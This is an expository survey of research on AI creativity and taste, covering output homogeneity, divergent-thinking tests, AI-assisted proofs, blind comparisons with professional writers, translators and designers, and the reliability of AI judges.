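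Models can plan ahead to some extent. Elkins describes research at Anthropic in which a model writing rhymed couplets picked out possible rhyme words before it began a line, then wrote the line to end on one of them. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote the line towards another. But this planning covered only a line or two. Elkins thinks models writing without an outline or revision still struggle to coordinate a whole novel, though she doubts the limitation is permanent.

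### Why models sound alike

If models can make unlikely choices, their writing shouldn't sound as similar as it does. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that help from generative AI made people's stories more creative but also more like one another. Researchers have since measured how much the models themselves repeat each other and looked for the causes.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models and described 25 of them in detail. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer each request 50 times. They then used software to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarity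 between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that those figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a style even when their ideas differ. Pairs of answers with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

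Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers involved a river. This may not set the models apart from people, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but neither study reports how often people do so now. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, then left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

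One cause of the sameness is that the people who rate answers prefer familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model, one that had been through pretraining only, gave it a higher probability. The paper expresses this preference as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π(y | x) + ε

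Here *r* is the score for answer *y* to request *x*, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π is the probability that the base model gives that answer, and ε is noise. The number α measures how much the raters favor familiar answers. Its estimated value was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

Preference training rewards high scores but also penalises the model for moving too far from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

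π(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The second factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on π raised to the power γ. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α and β were equal, γ would be 2 and the temperature 0.5. If the four words in the table were complete answers, preference training would then raise the probability of "empty" from 60 to 83 per cent, even if readers liked "quiet" just as much.

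Raters aren't the only cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose intermediate versions are published. The version trained to reason step by step kept 38 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning. Most of its loss came during fine-tuning on answers written by two other models, before preference training. The version trained to answer directly kept 34 per cent, and preference training accounted for more of its loss. The versions that skipped both stages and went straight to training with verifiable rewards kept 93 per cent on average.

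The training that reduced variety also had a benefit. When Karouzos and colleagues had the models write stories, an AI judge preferred those from the two fully trained versions to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. But 16 attempts at a story now contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9. A publisher who asks such a model for a story may be pleased with it, but if ten publishers ask, they may all get much the same story. This homogenisation would matter to them even if each story were better than before.

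These results are evidence against the idea that learning from past work causes the sameness. The base model had learned from an enormous range of past writing, and its output was more varied. Later training on a narrower set of approved answers reduced that variety.

Users can recover some of that range by changing the request. In one example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model told the same joke about a mugging each of the five times it was asked for a joke about coffee. When asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it wrote five different ones. This method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure. People rated the variety of the jokes at 3.01 on a four-point scale, up from 1.83, but asking for a list without probabilities scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the method did about as well as asking for all the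 answers at once, or slightly worse.

Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. *PRISM*, a paper from October 2026, still describes trained models as returning to a few familiar answers, which makes rarer and better ones harder to find.

### Tests of divergent thinking

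Psychologists have long tested creativity by measuring divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, a person lists ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning, estimated from the contexts where they usually appear. "Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer".

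Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several models scored higher than the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth. At a high temperature, GPT-4's average score was higher than 72 per cent of people's. The team also found that human writers scored higher than three models on an automatic measure of how widely the ideas ranged in haikus and film synopses.

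Other research has found similar results. Huang, Liu and Yang's review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), which covers work up to June 2026, finds that models do better than the average person in most comparisons but worse than the best people. The University of Essex's *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (2025) reports that only 0.28 per cent of AI responses reached the level of the top 10 per cent of people.

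Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that larger models scored higher on divergent creativity, but that each tenfold increase in size brought a smaller gain. Their paper, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured the variety of ideas in problem-solving, research and stories, and found that it stayed level or fell as models became larger or newer. They suggest that training which emphasises correct answers may limit this variety.

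These scores don't show who writes better. The word test scores each list separately, so it doesn't detect repetition between lists. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of theirs. The test also doesn't measure whether the words are useful, so ten words picked at random from a dictionary might score well. Choosing the best ideas is the part of creative work that depends on taste, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues say researchers have hardly explored how well models choose among their own.

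### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics offers a better test of whether a system trained on past work can produce something new and valuable, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

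The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard methods take roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes roughly *n*³ steps for *n* points. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and had used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save only about 1 per cent of the steps if nothing else changed, but even a reduction this small contradicts the assumptions.

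The proof uses triangles, meaning sets of three points that all connect to one another, in sparse and lopsided networks. Many of the ingredients were old. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), which appeared the same month, cites work on matrix multiplication from 1981 and 1982 and a 2018 paper connecting shortest paths with triangles. The new part was a route through this kind of material to algorithms that the field had assumed didn't exist. A model that merely repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have described both assumptions as probably true. Here a rearrangement of largely familiar parts overturned what specialists believed, although Deresiewicz calls it "a stupidity" to say that creativity is only the rearrangement of existing parts.

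The Riemann hypothesis is far better known. It sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, almost a year after Cropley's press release, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier setting and moving to one where he thought two ideas might combine. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

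The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof is new and correct but has almost no craft taste, which is one reason some mathematicians complain that such results add little understanding.

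Four days later, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts considers one of the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture was that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid, so the AI had to show that some solids break this rule.

Together these results refute the claim that learning from past work rules out originality. Cropley had said that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture whose ideas were "not tied to past statistical patterns", but Claude is a language model. Kelly's example of a machine that solves a great open problem is no longer hypothetical, though a person guided the search in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

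A novelist could fairly answer that fiction has no equivalent of Lean. A model can make a million bad attempts at a proof and Lean can reject them, but no program can reliably do that with a million bad chapters, so Deresiewicz's doubt about judging the results still stands for art. People had also already posed all of these questions and judged them worth answering. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof, so Claude didn't need to recognize that the problem was important.

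## How does AI creative work compare with that of professionals?

Fiction and design can be tested with blind comparisons, in which judges choose between works without knowing who or what made them. This stops judges from marking a work down because a machine made it, but it is a far weaker check than a proof checker such as Lean. The result depends on who the judges are, and it covers only the finished work, so a reader who likes a page can't tell whether its maker threw away many worse ones. Since 2025, researchers have used blind comparisons to compare AI with professional writers, translators and designers.

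### Fifty authors in 450 words

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. For each passage of up to 450 words, the writers received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

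The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work, leaving out the passage that the writers had imitated. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI. The writers never judged pairs containing their own work. In some comparisons, the judges chose the better-written passage, and in others, the one closer to the author's style.

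The study reports its results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers pick the AI passage 70 times out of 100, its odds are 70/30, or about 2.3, and the human passage's odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything above 1 favours AI. If *p* is the share of choices that go to AI, then

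OR = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

The square makes the ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them, so the table gives each ratio first and then the share of choices it implies for AI.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
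| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Trained readers rejected the prompted models' prose nearly three-quarters of the time, then preferred the fine-tuned models' prose a modest majority of the time (95 per cent confidence interval about 52 to 63 per cent). General readers thought the AI passages were better written in both rounds.

But the general readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. The 57 per cent is therefore a slight preference among people with very different tastes. Hume would have consulted only the trained readers, but a publisher would want to hear from both groups, since most people who buy novels have never taken a writing course.

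### What put the trained readers off

Some of the passages that trained readers rejected were by GPT-4o, and the fine-tuned passages they later preferred were all by the same model, so a fixed limit of the model can't explain the rejection. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons readers gave. General readers tended to mention flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while trained readers wrote about narrative voice, a character's inner life, and what the imagery and syntax added to the meaning.

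In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), an interview for the University of Michigan's School of Information, Dhillon said the experts disliked how the prompted models over-explained emotions, used stock metaphors and wrote with a smoothness that felt unearned. Fine-tuning on an author's books removed much of this. An AI-text detector identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

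This fits the evidence that the sameness of a model's output comes largely from its later training. In Chiang's view, a program's prose must be either bland or derivative. The trained readers did find the prompted prose bland. They liked the derivative prose, but the task had asked for imitation, so they had no reason to penalize it for being derivative.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the writers which of their preferred passages had come from AI. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. Some decided that the value of writing lay more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the text. That may be right, but it is a different standard from the one they had applied as judges.

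The fine-tuned models won most of their comparisons on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, although the lead was statistically clear for only 21. Dhillon named Tony Tulathimutte as an author whose style the model still struggled to imitate. He suggested that Tulathimutte's few books left little to train on, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relation between the amount of training text and the results. He also suggested that Tulathimutte's transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to copy without making them tamer, which seems more likely.

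Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This compares raw text with a finished book and leaves out the work of planning, selecting and editing. Even the short fine-tuned passages were edited, since the researchers ran them through GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrasing. Winning a blind test also doesn't guarantee sales. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions another study by Chakrabarty, of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI sold less than the others.

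### Decisions the authors had already made

The instructions for these passages settled much of the content in advance. In one passage, written in the style of Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, a character named Ifemelu, emboldened by white wine, had to talk frankly at a liberal dinner party about being Black in America and dating a white person. The passage had to end as she prepares to tell the guests about her ex-boyfriend. Adichie had already decided who should speak, what she should say and where to stop. The remaining choices mostly required craft taste, with a little editorial taste in choosing details. The task hardly required vision, because someone else had conceived both the book and the voice.

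Readers compared the quality of the model's writing with that of a talented younger writer imitating Adichie, not with Adichie's own passage. Few novelists make a living from such imitation. The result is strong evidence about ghostwriting and commissioned imitation, but much weaker evidence about how AI compares with a novelist writing something of her own.

### Complete stories

Other tests used whole stories, which a model has to begin and end by itself. In 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked readers to rate them and guess which were AI. The human stories came from Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who by his count have sold around 15 million books between them (Lawrence, 2025). Readers couldn't reliably tell the difference and preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred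 AI-written short stories*. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, a major Italian novelist. They rated the AI stories slightly higher.

*Bot or not* is a much larger study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. In its first experiment, 1,498 adults each read a story by either a person or ChatGPT, and they rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes a test in which 1,682 people read six stories and rated the AI ones 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent more engaging. The researchers told readers who had written each story, sometimes falsely, so the comparison wasn't strictly blind. But human and AI stories alike carried both true and false labels, so the labels are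 unlikely to explain the AI stories' lead. The participants could not tell the two kinds apart, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) concluded from this research that people "might be pretty happy with bot-generated prose". That seems fair for very short fiction. But with only a few stories on each side, the result depends partly on which stories were chosen, and a different Moravia story might have won. Lawrence's contributors are also known for long novels, and 350 words gave them little chance to do what readers buy those novels for.

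Readers who see one story at a time can also miss repetition across stories. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews earlier studies that examined many outputs together. One compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people and found that the models repeatedly used rhyme, four-line stanzas and the word "we". Another found that AI stories repeated one another's plot elements, while human plots rarely recurred. The review also cites a 2024 assessment by professional writers, in which stories by successful authors passed three to ten times as many tests of creativity as AI stories did. The models in that assessment are now old, but the contrast between the professionals' judgments and the general readers' ratings resembles the one that Chakrabarty and colleagues found before fine-tuning.

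There is little comparable evidence for novels. Lawrence thought human writers would win every time if he could get readers to finish eight 20,000-word novellas, but he had no practical way to test this. Dhillon told UMSI that a model could probably keep imitating an author's voice in longer work, but that keeping plot, pacing and character consistent over a whole book would be harder. He expected a writer to guide the model scene by scene.

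*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compared a specialised model with two more recent general ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using automatic checks of the narrative instead of readers. All the models did relatively badly at holding back explanation until a scene needed it. The paper suggests that the general models struggle with this because developers train them to answer questions and clear up uncertainty. Novelists often want to maintain uncertainty for hundreds of pages.

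### Thirty pages of a translated novel

Literary translation allows a longer test of craft. The author has already supplied the plot, characters and order of events, but the translator still has to choose every word. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) used roughly the first 8,000 words, about 30 pages, of each of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. All had published English translations by professionals. For the AI versions, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 translate the text in sections, then review and revise the results. Access to the models cost $400 for the whole experiment.

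Fifteen keen readers each took two of the books and read both translations of each opening from start to finish. After at least a day's break, they compared the same pages side by side, in passages of about 300 words, and marked good and bad phrasing.

After the full reading, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, a margin small enough to be due to chance. When they compared the versions side by side, they chose the human one in 522 of 772 comparisons (68 per cent), a statistically significant result. They were still fairly or very willing to go on with the AI version in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for the human one. One reader picked out a sentence from a novel by Wiesław Myśliwski, which the AI had translated as "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". In Bill Johnston's translation, the legs "won't do what they're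 told to".

The readers could not reliably tell the AI translation from the human one. Even after reading both, they identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 cases, when guessing would have given about 15. Some relied on the belief that AI uses more dashes or avoids swearing, but they did no better than chance. In 28 of the 30 cases, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one.

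The AI translations differed most from the human ones in how uneven they were. The quality of their phrasing varied more than the human translator's in 13 of the 15 books. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42 per cent of the AI passages, compared with 12 per cent of the human passages. A 30-page opening would therefore contain about eleven such passages from the AI and three from the translator. This may be one reason why AI does so well in single-page tests, since a reader of one page, unlike a reader of the whole novel, has a fair chance of seeing none of its weak passages.

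The averages also hide large differences between books, and the professional translation was evidently not always better. Readers chose the AI version in 4 per cent of the passages from one novel and 88 per cent of those from another, *Hooked*, where both readers preferred the AI version.

Working in English may also have helped the AI, since models are trained on more English than any other language. In a small additional test, Ferstler and colleagues had five native speakers compare human and AI translations of two books into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five correctly identified the AI. The AI's Polish translation used a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles" where the human translator had used the ordinary word for "obituary".

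### Prize-winning designs

Prose tests that supply the content can't show whether a model has good ideas. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, using 403 briefs derived from award-winning designs. Each brief stated the subject and purpose but left the concept, imagery and layout to the designer. One asked for a poster that would encourage people to join a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal and make clear that they needed a ticket.

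A hundred of the briefs came from the winners of *100 Beste Plakate*, a poster competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The other 303 came from the 2026 ADC Annual Awards and covered 20 categories, including packaging, books and photography. Six image models each produced one image per brief. An AI judge, gpt-6.1-sol, then scored each image and each winning design separately, without being told which was which. The table converts the average scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

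| Maker | Posters: overall | Posters: originality | Posters: visual organisation | ADC: overall | ADC: originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 65.4 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 80.2 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
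| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 61.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 61.8 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 65.3 |

All six models scored below the winners on originality in both competitions. On the posters, all six scored above the winners on visual organisation, which covers composition, spacing and how the design guides the eye. ArtArk's overall lead depends on the weight given to originality, which Chen and colleagues set at 30 per cent of the total. ArtArk would fall behind the winners if that weight rose above about 43 per cent for the posters or 36 per cent for the ADC designs.

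In advertising, an ADC category with 15 briefs, ArtArk scored 0.7 points above the winners, and the other five models scored between 3.5 and 9.8 points below them. But one result casts doubt on the scoring. The judge gave an award-winning campaign for Squarespace's domain names 65 points and ArtArk's version 87. The jury may have made a mistake, or it may have seen more of the campaign than the judge did, because the benchmark used only the first image on each winner's page, which could be a detail or a single frame of a film.

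The study has other weaknesses. No designers scored the work, and the AI judge had also written the briefs. Each model made only one image per brief, so it couldn't make up for an unlucky attempt. The benchmark's code is hosted under an online account called ArtArk-AI, which suggests the researchers are connected to the top-ranked model but doesn't establish that they made it. ArtArk's narrow win deserves little weight until someone independent repeats the test.

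The originality gap is more convincing, because it appears for every model, including ArtArk. AI judges may also be biased towards AI work. In the translation study, every automatic measure favoured the AI versions that readers had liked less. If the judge in *DesignTaste* has a similar bias, the originality gap may be wider than measured, and the models' lead in visual organisation may be smaller. Some of the winning posters were deliberately experimental, and a judge that rewards tidiness would give them lower scores.

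### Sentences, pages and ideas

The case that AI has caught up with professionals is strongest for craft taste over a page or less. Fine-tuned models from 2024 could already write passages that trained readers preferred to those of promising young writers. Newer models, without such fine-tuning, translated novels well enough that readers couldn't tell the results from human translations. AI seems to be at a similar level in layout, although the evidence comes from a single AI judge.

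AI did not match professional translators at sustaining quality over thirty pages, and nobody has shown in a blind test that it can do so over a whole novel. Its designs also had weaker central ideas than the human ones. That comparison was demanding, because each human design had won a prize, and most working designers never win one. A model could score five points below the winners and still produce better ideas than the designer a small publisher can afford.

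The prizewinners also had an advantage because designers normally sketch many ideas and submit the best, while each model was judged on its first attempt. Bennett Miller kept about one in every five thousand of the images he generated. If *DesignTaste* had allowed forty attempts per brief, the best would probably have come closer to the winners on originality, provided that a person or a machine could identify it.

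## Can AI tell good creative work from bad?

If a model draws forty covers for the hotel novel, somebody still has to pick one. An art director could do it, or the publisher could use a second model. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), AI laboratories increasingly use another model to judge whether their new model writes better stories. Its judgment is useful only if it can tell better work from worse.

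### Turning choices into scores

There is no rule for deciding which of two good posters is better, so a programmer can't program one into a model. But people can usually say which poster they prefer, even when they can't explain why, and a model can learn from those preferences.

The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952. It gives each work a strength, *s*, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing work *i* over work *j* is

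P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose 30 people compare each pair of three posters for a film festival. Strengths of 4 for poster A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit their choices exactly:

| Pair | What people chose | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 of 30 chose A | 4/(4 + 2) = 67% |
| B against C | 20 of 30 chose B | 2/(2 + 1) = 67% |
| A against C | 24 of 30 chose A | 4/(4 + 1) = 80% |

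The last comparison wasn't strictly necessary, because the model can predict its result from the other two. A's odds against B are two to one, and so are B's against C, so the model predicts odds of four to one for A against C. People therefore need to compare only some of the 4,950 pairs that a hundred posters make. Real choices never fit the model exactly, so a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

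These strengths cover only the posters that people have compared. The reward model used in preference training goes further, because it calculates a score from the work itself and can therefore judge a poster that nobody has seen. If *r* is the natural logarithm of *s*, the same formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Posters A, B and C have *r* scores of about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Developers show the network many pairs and adjust it each time to widen the gap between the scores of the chosen work and the rejected one.

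A Bradley–Terry score reflects how many people prefer a work, but not how strongly. If 60 per cent of people mildly prefer a bland poster and the other 40 per cent love its rival, the bland one gets the higher score. Scores also can't represent preferences that form a cycle, such as when most people prefer poster A to B, B to C and C to A. If the margins are equal, all three posters get the same score, and the formula predicts an even split for every pair.

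Scoring works out of ten would address both problems, since scores record how much each person likes a work, and their averages always put the works in a consistent order. But people seem to score works less reliably than they compare them. In an experiment for the *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts scored images one at a time and also compared them directly. The rankings implied by their scores often conflicted with their own comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another more when comparing than when scoring.

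Models also pick up taste, less systematically, from the literary criticism that Weatherby mentioned to Nguyen. Criticism includes people's reasons for their preferences, which ratings leave out. Nguyen compares her education as a designer to the training of a model. She spent her adolescence scrolling through posters, magazine scans and websites until she could identify a typeface on sight, and later refined her work with feedback from peers and mentors.

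Nguyen doubts that more of the same will produce great work, and says that Claude Opus 4.8 hasn't written a story she enjoys more than those by Lydia Davis. But even if the model can't write stories that good, it might still recognise that Davis's are better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found some evidence that models can write and judge differently. It followed two families of open models through their training. The stories they wrote became more predictable at each stage, but when they acted as judges, their preferences barely shifted towards predictable stories.

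### Shortcuts in a taste test

The obvious way to test a model's taste is to show it pairs of works that experts have already compared. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, a paper from October 2026, mainly describes how this can go wrong. Xiaofan Wu and colleagues assembled 250 pairs: 80 visual ones, such as posters and photographs, 60 about books, 60 about brands and 50 from technology. Three experts picked the better work in each pair.

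Two programs often matched the experts' choices without examining any of the posters. One always chose the first item and matched the experts 95.6 per cent of the time, because the better work usually came first. The other looked only for a telltale word in the filenames and matched them 91.2 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues then shuffled the order and tested five models. All five agreed with the experts on every one of the 170 book, brand and technology pairs, and on 84 to 91 per cent of the visual pairs. The three experts had been unanimous on all 170 book, brand and technology pairs, which suggests that most of these pairs set decent work beside obviously bad work. The perfect scores therefore may not show mastery of craft taste. A publisher needs help choosing between two good covers, but rarely needs it to reject one with an illegible title. Wu and colleagues say that an area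 where every model gets full marks should count as unmeasured.

The visual scores are also weak evidence of which model has the best taste. With only 80 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Gemma 3, a small open model, scored 90 per cent, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra scored 87.5. A taste score is hard to interpret without knowing what a program that ignored the work would have scored and how often the experts agreed.

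Models score much lower when the choices are harder. The *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* has 400 sets of about three images each, matched by subject, with the correct answers based on the judgments of ten experts per set. A model had to pick both the best and the worst image correctly with the images shown in three different orders. The top system of 26 did this for 26.5 per cent of sets, compared with 68.9 per cent for human experts.

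*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find what was wrong with a design as well as score it. Twelve models' scores for web pages agreed moderately well with those of professional designers. The models then saw two versions of a page, one of which the researchers had deliberately spoiled, and had to identify the spoiled version, the kind of fault and its location. The best model got all three right in 24.7 per cent of cases. An art director who sends back a draft has to say what to change, so a model that can only rank drafts would do only part of the job.

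Models did better at judging whether an image suits its context, which is closer to editorial taste. A picture of an empty dining room, for example, might be lovely but wrong for a thriller. In *AesCanvas* (2026), the best general model answered 91.7 per cent of such questions correctly. Models built to assess beauty got fewer than 30 per cent right, largely because they accepted images that didn't fit.

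### AI judges of short stories

AI judges have had some of their worst results with fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), 115 people rated 200 very short stories without knowing who had written them. Half came from a Reddit writing forum and half from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The raters and an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities.

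| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People saw little difference between the human and AI stories, although they found the AI stories more detailed and, surprisingly, more authentic. The AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave them all full marks for creativity and originality. Its ratings were also a poor guide to which human stories people liked. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, its agreement with people was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Agreement was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which partly depends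 on how much detail a story contains.

A judge that gives almost nothing but fives can't separate good stories from very good ones, so this was a serious failure. It is unclear how far it extends to other models, because Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, Llama 3.3, which was already old by August 2026. They also collected few human ratings, an average of 2.2 per story. Most of the raters were Italian and could read the stories in Italian, which for the human stories meant a translation by Gemini 3 Pro. Some may therefore have been judging an AI's phrasing in the human stories as well as the AI ones.

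The judge in *DesignTaste* may be biased towards AI work. A magazine that used a judge with that bias to sort submissions could reject human contributors in favour of AI stories that its readers liked no better.

### How far people agree

An AI judge that disagrees with people may have bad taste, or the people may disagree among themselves. The consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed in 1982 to measure creativity, takes this into account. Several people who know a field rate the same works independently, without being given a definition of creativity. If their ratings agree well enough, the average serves as the measure. Otherwise, there is no agreed verdict against which to test a person's judgment or an AI's.

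*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures on how well people agree about creative work. The table combines some of them with two from Chakrabarty and colleagues. The studies use slightly different statistics, but in all of them 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

| Judges | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | Which passage is closer to an author's style | 0.58 |
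| Readers | How suspenseful a sentence is | 0.52–0.57 |
| Trained readers | Which passage is better written | 0.42 |
| Joke writers | How funny a joke is | 0.40 |
| Comedians | How original a joke is | 0.19 |
| General readers | Which passage is closer to an author's style | 0.10 |
| General readers | Which passage is better written | 0.08 |

If each passage in a pair wins about half the time, a score of 0.42 means that two trained readers pick the same passage in 71 per cent of cases, and 0.08 means that two general readers do so in 54 per cent. An AI judge that matched a general reader 54 per cent of the time would do little better than chance, but it would agree with that reader as often as another general reader does.

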